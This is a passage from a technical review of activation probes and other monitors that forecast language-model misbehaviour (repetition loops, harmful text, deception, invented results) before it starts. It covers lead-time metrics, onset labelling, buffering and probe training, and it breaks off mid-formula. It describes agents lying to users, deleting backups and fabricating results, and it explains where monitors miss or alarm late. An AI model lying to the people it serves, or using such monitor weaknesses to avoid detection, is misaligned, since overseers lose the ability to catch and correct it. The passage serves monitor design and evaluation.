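The highest score a monitor can reach can depend heavily on which cases the test compares. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, Jia and colleagues put this ceiling at 0.99 across all their situations, because most were clearly safe or clearly dangerous. When they compared only runs that started from the same situation, with 30% of the reasoning written, the ceiling on the banking tasks was about 0.78. Labels from single runs can also make a correct risk estimate look wrong, because in some of their settings up to 21% of these labels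 recorded the less likely outcome for that situation.

A better target is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 30% of the prefixes given a 30% risk should lead to misbehaviour. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster that gives each of the 1,000 prefixes above a 20% risk is calibrated but doesn't help the operator tell them apart. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate risky prefixes from safer ones. The constant forecast scores 0.16 and the best possible forecast scores 0.15, which gives a Brier skill score of 1 − 0.15/0.16, or about 0.06. This is also the value of V for these prefixes, because the settled share of the variation equals the highest skill score any forecaster can reach. A skill score near zero may therefore mean that the forecaster is poor or that little was settled, and resampling can show which.

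Calibration matters because the operator uses the predicted risk to decide whether to redo a passage. Suppose that redoing a passage means a loss of 1 unit, letting the misbehaviour through means a loss of 5, and redoing always works. The operator should then redo any passage with a risk above 20%. On a prefix with a 30% risk, redoing reduces the expected loss by 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 units. A probe that reports 15% and 5% instead of 30% and 10% has the same AUROC of 0.66, but both numbers are below 20%, so the operator would never act on them. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves the general result for medical scores, that among all rescaled versions of a score, the one calibrated at the decision threshold brings the greatest benefit.

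Probes that rank cases about equally well can differ a lot in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained several kinds of probe to predict whether a model's forecasts of world events would prove correct. One kind, which learns how much weight to give each token's activation, was persistently overconfident. Another, which summarises how the activations vary together, ranked the forecasts about as well but was much better calibrated.

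### What activations add to the text

A probe reads numbers that nobody else sees, so it is tempting to think that it has access to secret information about the model's plans. In a strict sense it does not. The software computes every activation from the text so far and the model's weights, and anyone who has both could compute the same activation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* writes this as

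I(Y; A | O) = 0

where Y is the later behaviour, A is the activation and O is everything the model has read and written, with the weights held fixed. In words, the activation gives no further information about the behaviour to someone who already has O and unlimited computing power. Nor can it reveal the random draws still to come. A probe may have a real advantage over a text monitor that cannot see the whole input, for example because the operator's hidden instructions are missing, but a developer who claims such an advantage has to say so.

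In practice nobody has unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code that contains the enemy's plans. Decoding it adds no information in the strict sense, but a general can use only the decoded version. The paper defines a measure of *usable* information, which depends on what the reader can compute and which further computation can increase. A model's layers may similarly make information usable to a probe, by turning a long text into a vector from which a simple formula can estimate the risk.

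In one case studied by Jia and colleagues, an injection told an agent to change the password of a bank account. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, without mentioning a password. Six language models that read this reasoning put the risk close to zero. The agent then changed the password, and so did all four continuations from the same point. The outcome was probably settled by then, even though the six models could not predict it from the text. A probe might not have caught it either, because probes in the same experiments did not predict the outcome earlier than simple text classifiers.

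A probe can only use what the model has already computed. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of digits and asked whether a certain digit appeared an even or an odd number of times. The list determines the correct answer, but a probe for the model's eventual answer stayed near 50% while the model counted, and passed 90% only at the last digit. On easier questions, the probes could roughly predict the answer much earlier. Misbehaviour that depends on a long chain of intermediate results may likewise be hard to forecast until the chain is nearly complete, even when resampling shows that the outcome was already settled.

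For a single model and behaviour, the resampling by Kortukov and colleagues took between 4 and 40 hours on up to four data-centre graphics processors. Training a linear probe on the results took minutes at most on an ordinary processor. The developer does the resampling once, to produce the training labels, and the probe can then estimate the risk in every new response with almost no extra computation.

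## Marking the onset and choosing how far ahead to warn

Resampling shows how likely misbehaviour is from a given point in a response. To measure how early an alarm came, somebody also has to mark where the misbehaviour began in every bad response. The developer then has to decide how much warning is enough, which depends on what happens after the alarm.

### Who marks the onset, and how far they agree

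The most carefully checked onsets come from De Negri and colleagues, who tested their evaluation method, PREWARN, on repetition loops. A model in a loop repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit, here 4,096 tokens. Looping is a fault rather than a danger, but it has a fairly definite first token.

The team sampled responses from Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge every response that hit the limit. The judge first decides whether the repetition serves a purpose, as when a model checks one candidate number after another. The test suggested in its prompt is to delete every repetition but the first and see whether the answer loses anything it needs. If the response is a true loop, the judge quotes the words where the loop begins, and software finds them in the text. The onset is the first token of the first copy of the repeated passage,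 although a reader could not know at that point that the passage would repeat.

Four people then checked the judge's work on 1,024 test responses. They confirmed 97% to 99% of its loop verdicts, depending on the model, but agreed with it less often about where the loops began. Among the confirmed loops, they kept 92% of the judge's onsets for Llama, 87% for Mistral and 74% for Apertus. Most corrections were small. For Llama and Mistral, 97% of the judge's onsets lay within 64 tokens of the reviewer's. For Apertus, 13 of 139 were off by at least 256 tokens, and ten of those were 380 to 1,250 tokens too late.

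Independent readers would probably agree less than this, because the reviewers saw the judge's onset and its reasons before they decided. Only one person read each response, so the study cannot show how often two people would pick the same token.

The onset of a fabricated name is easier to locate. Suppose a model writes "The study was led by Professor Ilse Varnholt" and no such person exists. The obvious onset is "Ilse". One could also argue for "Varnholt", because a real professor might be called Ilse, or for "Professor", because the model has to produce some name after that word. These candidates are only a few tokens apart, or about a tenth of a second at 50 tokens a second. A wrong label for whether the name is invented matters more, because it creates a false onset or removes a real one. Obeso and colleagues found disagreements of this kind when they had their labels rechecked.

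Harmful text is difficult on both counts. Li, Sheng and colleagues started with 43,628 responses already labelled as harmful or harmless overall. They used a language model to label each sentence, then kept only the responses whose sentence labels agreed with the overall label, which removed 9% of the harmful responses and 45% of the harmless ones. The paper describes no other filter, so the sentence labeller apparently found something harmful in almost half of the responses labelled harmless. The instruction to mark any sentence that was "harmful or sensitive" may partly explain this. Dropping the disputed responses makes the dataset cleaner, but a live monitor will still have to handle such cases.

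One response in the dataset shows how hard it can be to choose the first harmful token. The user asks for some numbers in order, a poem about the ocean, steps for breaking into someone's email, and a breakfast recipe, and the model provides all four. For the third, it repeats the user's words, condemns such acts, announces that it will give the steps anyway, and then gives the first one. The harmful part could begin at the repeated request, at the announcement or at the first instruction. The earliest and latest of these are 33 words apart.

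Where the onset falls also depends on the provider's rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of text monitors, introduces a "controversial" label for content that some policies forbid and others allow. On a strict public benchmark, one of its monitors scored 91 out of 100 when it counted controversial prompts as unsafe and 76 when it counted them as safe. On a more permissive benchmark, counting them as safe raised the score from 68 to 81. The policies differed less on responses than on prompts, but a stricter policy can still move the onset to an earlier sentence.

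Li, Guo and colleagues mark the first step that reveals whether an agent is lying or being honest, in both deceptive and honest runs. In an honest run, this is the step where the agent truthfully reports the problem. Marking both lets the researchers compare the two kinds of run before the decision. The marks are based on what the agent does, not on its supposed intention. The paper does not report who placed them or how often two people would choose the same step.

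People marking the onset could easily choose different steps. Suppose an agent finds a file missing at step 4, considers writing a substitute at step 5, creates it at step 6 and tells the user at step 9 that it has analysed the original. Step 6 fits the definition best. Someone who cares mainly about what the user hears would choose step 9, and someone reading the chain of thought might choose step 5.

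*AgentDecept* (2026) avoids part of this problem by staging some of the lies. Real examples of concealment and evasive answers were scarce, so the researchers asked a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to write deceptive and honest versions of a dialogue and identify the turns and words that mattered. A model should be able to locate a lie it was asked to write, but staged lies may be more obvious than spontaneous ones. The onset of concealment is hard to mark even in staged examples, because an omission has no first token. The best option is probably to mark the point where an honest agent would have disclosed the information.

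### How the onset changes the lead time

If a developer places every onset 60 tokens later, every lead time grows by 60 tokens, although the monitor is no better.

Suppose a model starts repeating a 60-token passage, with copies beginning at tokens 800, 860 and 920. A probe raises an alarm at token 780. A simple text rule that counts repeated words raises one at token 870, shortly after the second copy begins. A negative lead time means the alarm came after the onset.

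| Position of the onset | Lead time of the probe | Lead time of the text rule |
|---|---|---|
| First copy (token 800) | 20 | −70 |
| Second copy (token 860) | 80 | −10 |
| Third copy (token 920) | 140 | 50 |

If the onset is marked at the third copy, the text rule appears to give early warning, although it can only detect repetition that has already begun. There is a case for marking it there, since a reader might not be sure of the loop any sooner. Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003), in *The seizure prediction characteristic*, similarly place a seizure's onset at the first unambiguous seizure pattern in the EEG, as judged by certified specialists. Some of the warning time in seizure studies may therefore come from a period when the seizure had begun but was still ambiguous.

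Errors in single labels also matter. When the judge places an onset several hundred tokens too late, the text just before it is already looping, and an alarm there is wrongly counted as a warning. De Negri and colleagues measured how human corrections to the labels changed the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that a monitor flags. For Apertus, the share fell by up to 5 percentage points on familiar kinds of prompts and by up to 12 on new ones. For the other two models, where the judge made few large errors, it changed by about one point at most.

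Researchers also disagree about how to score an alarm that comes before the onset. De Negri and colleagues found one study of harmful text that accepts any alarm up to the end of the first unsafe sentence. The evaluation of Qwen3Guard counts an alarm as a hit only if it falls within the first unsafe sentence, and lists earlier alarms separately. A study of fabricated content treats an alarm before the onset as a miss.

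A developer can guard against much of this by asking two people to mark a sample of onsets independently, without showing them the judge's answer. The developer can then calculate each lead time twice, from the earliest plausible onset and from the latest. If most alarms come before the earliest plausible onset, the monitor gives early warning whichever plausible onset is used.

### Intervention time and occurrence period

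Winterhalder and colleagues introduced the intervention time, which they called the seizure prediction horizon, and the occurrence period. Suppose an alarm sounds at noon, with an intervention time of 3 minutes and an occurrence period of 30 minutes. The patient has until 12:03 to prepare, and a seizure before then counts as missed because the warning came too late. The patient then stays on guard until 12:33, and a seizure during that period makes the alarm correct. If no seizure has occurred by 12:33, the alarm was false.

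The treatment determines the intervention time. Winterhalder and colleagues estimate that an implanted device may need only a few seconds to control a seizure, whereas a patient who has to leave a swimming pool or a busy street needs at least tens of seconds. The treatment also limits the occurrence period. A drug or an electrical stimulus has to keep working for as long as the seizure might come, so a longer period means more side effects, and a patient who only gets a warning spends longer in fear.

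In practice the values vary widely. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Using Hybrid DenseNet–ViT Network with Attention Fusion* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) follows an older convention of 3 and 30 minutes. *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that no common criteria exist and uses an intervention time longer than the occurrence period. *Seizure prediction: The impact of long prediction horizons* (Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2007) tests a range of values.

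| Study | Intervention time | Occurrence period |
|---|---|---|
| Winterhalder and colleagues | 5 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Schelter and colleagues | 2 minutes to 4 hours | 15 minutes to 2 hours |

These choices also limit the lead times a study can report. Wu and colleagues report an average warning of 48 minutes, but they counted an alarm as correct only if it came 30 to 50 minutes before the seizure. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An effective fusion model for seizure prediction*, report lead times of 5 to 35 minutes, exactly the range that an intervention time of 5 minutes and an occurrence period of 30 minutes would allow. These figures are therefore weak evidence about when the brain begins to change.

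### Why a long occurrence period flatters the monitor

The longer the occurrence period, the more likely a seizure is to fall inside it by chance. Winterhalder and colleagues calculate that with one false alarm an hour and an occurrence period of 50 minutes, alarms at random times would "predict" 57% of seizures, and alarms at regular intervals would "predict" 83%.

A monitor that raises alarms at random would catch a fraction 1 − e^(−rT) of onsets, where r is the rate of alarms and T is the length of the occurrence period. The formula also works when length is measured in tokens. With one random alarm per 1,000 tokens on average, the monitor would catch 22% of onsets with an occurrence period of 250 tokens, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000, provided that enough text comes before the onset.

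A long occurrence period also makes a correct warning less useful. Schelter and colleagues measured this on 699 hours of seizure-free recordings and 105 seizures from four patients. For one patient, an intervention time of 2 minutes and an occurrence period of 2 hours gave a sensitivity of almost 80%. But half of the alarms were false, and the patient would have spent 15% of the time waiting for seizures that never came. Halving the occurrence period halved that waiting time but also reduced the sensitivity by 30%. The researchers chose the settings and measured the results on the same recordings, so the results would probably be worse for a new patient.

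A short occurrence period can be the best compromise. In *EEG Epilepsy Seizure Prediction*, Tavares compared several periods on 106 seizures from 36 patients and got the best results with ten minutes.

Some studies merge the two quantities into a single "prediction horizon", which hides the trade-off. Schelter and colleagues consider two false alarms a day, with an intervention time of 4 hours and an occurrence period of 2 hours. The patient has to be on guard for only 4 hours a day, because no seizure is expected during the intervention time. With a single six-hour horizon, that rises to 12 hours. The single horizon also inflates the sensitivity, because an alarm one second before the seizure counts as correct.

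### From seconds to tokens

For a language model, the intervention time in tokens is the time needed to act multiplied by the writing speed. An automatic stop needs about one token, because the software can read the probe's score and halt the model before it writes the next one. The 0.5 seconds for a second model in the table below is an assumption, and an operator would have to measure the actual time.

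| Response to the alarm | Time needed | At 50 tokens a second | At 200 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | one token | 1 | 1 |
| Check by a second model | 0.5 seconds | 25 | 100 |
| Human review while the model keeps writing | 1 minute | 3,000 | 12,000 |

Many chat responses are shorter than 3,000 tokens, so even an alarm at the first token would come too late for a one-minute review to finish before the response does. Pausing the model at the alarm cuts the intervention time to about one token, so an operator who plans to use human review should set up this pause before looking for a better forecaster.

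Operators should fix the intervention time in seconds and convert it to tokens for each model, since a faster model generates more tokens in the same time. The occurrence period should match how long the response to the alarm lasts, just as it would match how long a drug acts. If an alarm switches on a compute-heavy text monitor for the next 300 tokens, the occurrence period should be 300 tokens. If the alarm only makes the model resample one sentence, an occurrence period of 3,000 tokens makes little sense, because the new sentence may leave the later risk unchanged.

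### A chatbot and an agent

Suppose the model writes the response with the poem and the email break-in at 50 tokens a second. It repeats the user's request at token 240 and gives the first real instruction, which the operator takes as the onset, at token 285. The probe raises its alarm at token 250. With an intervention time of one token and an occurrence period of 100, the alarm predicts an onset between tokens 251 and 351, so it is correct. The lead time is 35 tokens, or 0.7 seconds. A check by a second model, which takes 25 tokens, would also finish in time, but a person would need another 2,965 tokens of lead time.

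If the operator had placed the onset at token 240, the same alarm would be a detection ten tokens late. The user would notice no difference, because either way the software stops the model before it gives any instruction. For a chatbot with an automatic stop, whether the alarm comes a few tokens before or after the onset often matters less than whether it is correct.

In another example, an agent tidying a company's cloud storage will delete the only backup at step 12. At each step, the agent writes 400 tokens in 8 seconds, and then a tool runs for 12 seconds. The probe raises its alarm at the end of step 9. Steps 10 and 11 take 40 seconds and writing the deletion command takes another 8, so the deletion will start 48 seconds after the alarm. If the agent keeps working during a one-minute review, the review will end 12 seconds too late. Converting the 1,200 tokens written before the deletion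 to time at 50 tokens a second would give a lead of only 24 seconds, because it leaves out the time the tools take to run.

The deletion command is harmless text until the software runs it, so the software could protect the backup without any forecast by holding every deletion until a person approves it. The early alarm still saves time, because the reviewer can start reading while the agent finishes steps 10 and 11. The agent then waits 12 seconds at the deletion instead of a full minute.

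### Holding back the output

Because a language model's output has no effect until the software releases it, an operator can turn a late detection into a successful intervention.

The simplest way is to buffer the output. With a buffer of 256 tokens, the software shows the user each token only after the model has written 256 more. At 50 tokens a second, the first word appears about five seconds late, and the text then follows at the usual speed. Once the model finishes, the software can check the remaining text and release it immediately, so a 1,000-token response is complete after about 20 seconds with or without the buffer.

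The required lead time is the intervention time minus the buffer length. With an automatic stop and a 256-token buffer, that is 1 − 256 = −255 tokens, so the alarm can come up to 255 tokens *after* the onset without the user seeing any of the misbehaviour. If a second model has to confirm the alarm before the stop, this limit falls to 231 tokens.

Holding the output in a buffer before the user sees it removes much of the need for forecasting in ordinary chat. It also makes the monitor's task easier, because the monitor can wait for the misbehaviour itself, which is usually better evidence than anything before it. The monitor built by Li, Sheng and colleagues stops a response only after flagging several words, four in their main tests. Waiting for more words made its alarms more reliable but also made it miss more harmful responses. With a buffer, the software can delete the flagged words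 before the user reads them.

The buffer only has to cover the detector's usual delay. If nearly all alarms come within 50 tokens of the onset, a 50-token buffer is enough and delays the first word by one second. If a response is shorter than the buffer, the detector can check all of it before the user sees anything. Products that hide the chain of thought already have a buffer. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens before its visible answer, the detector has 40 seconds to find signs of misbehaviour without adding to the user's wait.

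### When a forecast still helps

A buffer helps little when actions take effect immediately and holding each one would make the system useless. For example, an agent operating a website may click hundreds of times, too many for a person to want to approve each one. Often no single click is clearly wrong, so by the time a detector recognises that the agent is moving customer records to the wrong account, earlier clicks may already have moved some of them.

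Live conversation is another case, since few people would accept a five-second silence before every reply. The problem is smaller if the system writes text and then reads it aloud. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or three to four tokens a second, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second soon builds up text that can be checked before it is spoken. Only the opening words go out almost unchecked. A system that generates speech directly, at the speed of the conversation, builds up no unspoken output to check, so it would gain more from an early warning.

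A forecast can also save computation, but often little more than stopping the response at the onset of the failure would. Half of the loops from Apertus began before about token 820 and then ran to the limit of 4,096. Stopping a loop that starts at token 820 saves about 3,280 tokens, or more than a minute of generation. The median first alarm from a simple probe came 172 tokens before the onset, which would save only another three seconds. The gain is larger when the failure comes at the end of a long task. If an agent works for two hours and then invents its results, an alarm after 30 minutes saves an hour and a half.

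Finally, misbehaviour may be easier to prevent than to correct. De Negri and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the more often a sentence already appears in the text, the more likely the model is to write it again, so a loop probably becomes harder to leave with every round. After a late alarm, the software has to return to a point before the onset, but it must guess where that is. Going back too far discards good work, while not going back far enough makes the model continue from text that has already gone wrong. If the alarm comes before the onset, the software doesn't have to guess, because it can keep everything written so far and resample only what comes next.

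## Training a probe to warn early

To build a probe that forecasts misbehaviour instead of recognising it, the developer mainly changes the training data and can keep the classifier as simple as before. De Negri and colleagues systematically compared the main choices, using repetition loops as the misbehaviour.

### Collecting and labelling responses

The developer first samples responses from the model that the probe will monitor, using the same settings that users will get. De Negri and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts and used 1,701 of the prompts for training. Only 567 of the roughly 17,000 training responses from Apertus contained a loop. Collecting as many examples of misbehaviour that occurs in one response in 10,000 would take almost six million responses.

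Developers can save effort by using prompts that provoke the misbehaviour, or text from another model. With another model's text, the monitored model only reads while the software records its activations. Obeso and colleagues trained effective detectors of invented names this way. Using another model's text is riskier for early warning, because the monitored model may not be heading towards the misbehaviour as it reads. Its activations before the onset may therefore lack the signal that the probe should learn.

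The label tells the probe which tokens should score high. For a response whose misbehaviour begins at token o, De Negri and colleagues use

y_t = 1 if t ≥ o − K, and 0 otherwise

with K = 256. If a loop begins at token 800, every token from 544 onwards is positive, including the loop itself. Tokens 1 to 543 are negative, as is every token of a good response. Setting K to 0 would give the labels for an ordinary detector.

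These labels are crude. Tokens 543 and 544 get opposite labels even though nothing may have changed between them. If the loop was already inevitable at token 300, the labels are wrong for the next 243 tokens. If it was still avoidable at token 790, most of the positive tokens before the onset may contain no sign of it. The resampled risks that Kortukov and colleagues used as labels avoid this problem but take far more computation. De Negri and colleagues also tried labels that rise gradually towards the onset, but these did slightly worse than the sharp step.

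### Choosing a layer and the training tokens

Apertus has 32 layers, and a probe can read any of them. De Negri and colleagues trained probes at every layer except the lowest and compared their *warning coverage*, the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that a probe flags. All the probes separated looping responses from good ones, with an AUROC above 0.96, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. The best layer was 15 in Apertus and Llama, but 5 in Mistral.

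The team chose the layer with the highest warning coverage on validation data, which are responses kept out of both training and the final test. They set each threshold so that at most 1% of good responses raised an alarm. A layer qualified only if its probe also flagged at least 30% of the tokens after the onset. Without that condition, they might have chosen a probe that raises alarms early but fails to detect the loop once it starts.

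Some developers avoid choosing a layer by reading all layers at once, as He, Sel and colleagues did in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026). Each layer adds the outputs of two components to a running total, and most probes read that total. Their probes worked better when they read the components' outputs separately. However, these probes detect harmful exchanges, so the advantage may not carry over to early warning.

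A long failure can contain far more tokens than the period before it. A loop that runs from token 800 to token 4,096 contains 3,297 tokens, while the warning period before it contains only 256. A probe trained on all of them could do well by recognising loops and ignoring the warning period. De Negri and colleagues therefore trained only on the 256 tokens before the onset and the 256 after it.

The windows in good responses were placed at random. Loops in Apertus and Llama usually begin later than the point where a good response ends, so a probe could learn to flag late positions instead of upcoming loops. Taking the good windows from equally late positions would reduce this problem, if the developer has enough long, good responses.

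### Fitting the probe and smoothing its scores

The probe is the linear formula from before with one addition:

s_t = σ(w · LN(h_t) + b)

Layer normalisation (LN) puts each activation on a standard scale, so that one with unusually large numbers doesn't dominate. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty of −log(s_t) on positive tokens and −log(1 − s_t) on negative ones. On a positive token, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. Because negative tokens are much more common, developers usually give positive ones extra weight.

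Obeso and colleagues adapt the penalty to short errors such as an invented date. They weight tokens inside names, dates and citations ten times as heavily as other tokens. Late in training, only the highest-scoring token in each of these items counts, because the error may be in a single token.

Scores can jump from one token to the next, so many monitors average them before comparing them with the threshold. A moving average over the last M tokens is

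a_t = (s_t + s_{t−1} + … + s_{t−M+1}) / M

He and colleagues use M = 16 and average the values before σ squeezes them. An exponential average gives recent tokens more weight:

m_t = λ s_t + (1 − λ) m_{t−1}

Both averages delay the alarm. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and scores stay at 0.1, then jump to 0.9 and remain there. An unsmoothed monitor raises its alarm at the first high token. The exponential average with λ = 0.3 reaches the threshold at the fourth high token, and the 16-token average at the twelfth. But the averages also keep a single stray score from raising the alarm, since one score of 0.9 lifts the exponential average only to 0.34 and the 16-token average only to 0.15. The developer has to choose the smoothing before setting the threshold, because smoothing changes how often good responses reach it.

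### Comparing 26 training strategies

De Negri and colleagues trained probes for Apertus with 26 combinations of labels and training tokens. They set the thresholds so that at most 5% of good validation responses raised an alarm. On the test data, AUROC stayed between 0.9975 and 0.9998, but warning coverage ranged from about 4% to 21%. The table lists seven combinations, and its last column shows how many of the flagged loops had their first alarm before the onset.

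| Training tokens | K | AUROC | Warning coverage | First alarm before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 around the onset | 0 | 0.9981 | 4% | 48% |
| 512 around the onset | 0 | 0.9987 | 11% | 54% |
| 512 around the onset | 128 | 0.9993 | 16% | 63% |
| 512 around the onset | 256 | 0.9994 | 19% | 66% |
| All | 0 | 0.9997 | 17% | 55% |
| All | 256 | 0.9997 | 21% | 59% |
| All | 1,024 | 0.9996 | 19% | 65% |

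The probe in the first row had to separate the tokens just before the onset from those just after it. This is probably almost impossible, since the first copy of a repeated passage isn't yet a repetition. Labelling the last 256 tokens before the onset as positive improved both measures, whether the probe trained on a window or on everything.

The evidence for the 512-token window itself is weaker. De Negri and colleagues chose it because it had the highest warning coverage on the validation data at the stricter 1% false-alarm rate, but its lead over training on all tokens with K = 1,024 was tiny. Both figures round to 7.4%.

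The probes' AUROC ranking was largely the same on the validation and test data, so the small differences in AUROC were not just noise. But those differences had little to do with early warning. De Negri and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The test ranking by warning coverage had a τ of only 0.33 with the validation ranking by AUROC, compared with 0.94 with the validation ranking by warning coverage.

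Loops may exaggerate the contrast, because each one fills hundreds or thousands of tokens and almost any probe detects it eventually. AUROC may separate probes better when the misbehaviour is subtler. But a developer who wants early warnings still has to select probes directly for how early they warn.

### Probes with low-rank adapters

A linear probe can use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the activation. Low-rank adapters change the activations so that the probe can extract more. A model's layers multiply activations by large tables of numbers. An adapter leaves such a table, W, unchanged and adds the product of two smaller tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. The developer trains the probe together with the adapters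 in all layers up to it.

Adapters also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues accept this but add a penalty during training to keep the changes small. Their monitor needs no extra computation, but users get a slightly different model. De Negri and colleagues keep the original model for writing, so every token must pass through the adapted layers a second time. This second pass repeats about half of the model's computation with adapters up to layer 15 of 32, and nearly all of it with adapters up to layer 30.

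On Llama-3.3-70B, adapters raised the AUROC for invented names, dates and citations from 0.87 to 0.90. For loops in Apertus, an adapted probe at layer 15 had a warning coverage of 52%, compared with 19% for the ordinary probe at the same layer. But the share of flagged loops whose first alarm came before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags came long before the onset, with the adapted probe flagging 35% of the tokens that preceded the 256-token warning period, compared with 6% for the ordinary probe. An operator who acts on the first alarm would therefore gain little from the second pass.

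### AERIC

*AERIC* (2026) applies short-range forecasting to dialogue with implicit harm, such as a kind-sounding reply that drifts towards encouraging self-harm. Its monitor reads one layer of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, compresses each activation to 128 numbers and passes these to three linear classifiers, called heads.

- The *hazard* head estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. Its label is 1 when 0 ≤ o − t ≤ 16, so only the onset and the 16 tokens before it are positive. The onsets come from the dataset by Li, Sheng and colleagues, where the first harmful token is largely a convention.
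- The *support* head recognises safe, supportive or calming text, to prevent alarms on replies that are emotional but appropriate.
- The *residual* head reads the difference between the current activation and a summary of the prompt's activations. It trains on safe and unsafe responses to the same 981 prompts, with a penalty of max(0, 1 − r_unsafe + r_safe), where r is the head's score. The penalty disappears once the unsafe response scores at least one point higher. Since both responses share a prompt, the head can't succeed simply by recognising dangerous prompts.

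The monitor combines the three scores as

g = hazard − α · support + β · residual

and smooths g with an exponential average, using λ = 0.3. The developers chose α and β from a short list of values. Each head has 128 weights and one constant, so the monitor has 3 × 129 = 387 trained numbers. It also stores between 1 and 1.6 million fixed numbers, mostly for the compression.

On DiaSafety, a set of 1,094 dialogue responses, AERIC's AUROC was 0.714 with Qwen3-8B and 0.718 with Gemma. On 550 pieces of advice from the Harmful Advice dataset, its AUROC was 0.858 and 0.829. Qwen3Guard's streaming text monitor, which has four billion parameters, scored 0.683 and 0.822 on the two datasets. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so AERIC's lead is uncertain. More importantly, these figures use the smoothed score at the end of each response, so they measure how well finished text is classified.

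The hazard head, which does the forecasting, also contributed less than one might expect. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 0.687 on Harmful Advice by itself. Adding the support head raised this to 0.843, and adding the residual head raised it to 0.858. Most of that gain came from recognising safe text.

A separate test measured how soon the monitor raised an alarm. The developers set the threshold so that at most 10% of safe responses in a calibration set triggered an alarm. They then gave the models harmful requests from HarmBench and SocialHarmBench, with an instruction to answer directly and not refuse.

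| Requests and model | Alarm within 8 tokens | Alarm within 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 58% | 64% |
| HarmBench, Gemma | 34% | 47% |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 64% | 68% |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma | 68% | 74% |

The test doesn't show that an alarm within 64 tokens is an early warning, because nobody marked where the harmful text began or whether a given response became harmful at all. Most of the alarms came within eight tokens, when the model had written almost nothing, so the monitor may largely have been reacting to the request. The test also doesn't show how often harmless requests would raise an alarm, because every request was harmful.

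Qwen3Guard flagged only 7% to 33% of the same responses within 64 tokens. But it used its built-in threshold, while AERIC's threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration responses. The comparison would be fairer if both had the same false-alarm rate.

The evidence on speed is stronger. On 63 harmful prompts, AERIC added about 27 milliseconds, or 2.34%, to the time Qwen3-8B needed to write up to 64 tokens. Qwen3Guard added 79.4%.

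### Forecasting the answer's average activation

A forecast from the prompt alone gives the longest possible lead time. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) describes a "metamodel" that uses the activations Qwen3.5-9B computes while processing a prompt to predict the average activation over its answer. For training, they sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts and used the mean of the four answers' average activations as the target.

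R² measures a metamodel's accuracy, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average over all prompts. A linear metamodel reached 0.78, and a neural network with 134 million parameters reached 0.87. On two datasets unlike the training prompts, the network still scored 0.73 and 0.68.

Much of this accuracy may come from the prompt's topic, since a question about bread usually gets an answer about bread. In one experiment, the predictor forecast Qwen3.5's answers with an R² of 0.86 from Qwen3.5's own activations and 0.81 from those of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same prompts. The older model's activations can't contain Qwen3.5's plans, so most of the forecast must rely on features of the prompt that both models represent.

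To forecast behaviour, He and Jiralerspong trained linear probes on the average activations of real answers and applied them to the predicted average activations. They used WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected model behaviour, and tested on 532 prompts held out from training. A language model judged the answers. For comparison, they trained classifiers to predict the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations.

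The probes on the neural network's forecasts did better than the direct classifiers in all four categories, though some of the gains were small. The categories included safety failures, self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims of capability. Predicting the whole range of possible answers instead of their average did not consistently improve the results.

These forecasts assign the same score to every answer to a prompt, so they cannot predict which of four answers will be deceptive. They are best understood as a risk rating for the prompt. If the rating is high, an operator could switch on a more compute-intensive monitor before the model starts writing.

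### Waiting for more evidence

An operator can also reduce false alarms by requiring at least k flagged tokens among the last n before raising an alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least 4 of 16 harmless tokens is about 1 in 60,000. In practice the benefit is much smaller, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so its errors tend to come in runs.

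Seizure researchers use the same kind of rule, raising an alarm once enough recent windows look pre-seizure. Batista and colleagues also tested a stricter version that required three such stretches in the right order. It cut false alarms from 2.09 to 0.74 an hour, but it also lowered the average share of seizures predicted from 37% to 24%.

A stricter rule may not help once the developer adjusts the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate the same. De Negri and colleagues required 64 flagged tokens in a row and lowered the threshold until the false-alarm rate on the validation data was again at most 5%. For the adapted probe at layer 15 of Apertus, the share of flagged loops with a first alarm before the onset fell from 70% to 67%. For an adapted probe on Mistral, the median first alarm moved from 76 to 103 tokens after the onset.

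A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also takes the strength of each score into account. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − c)

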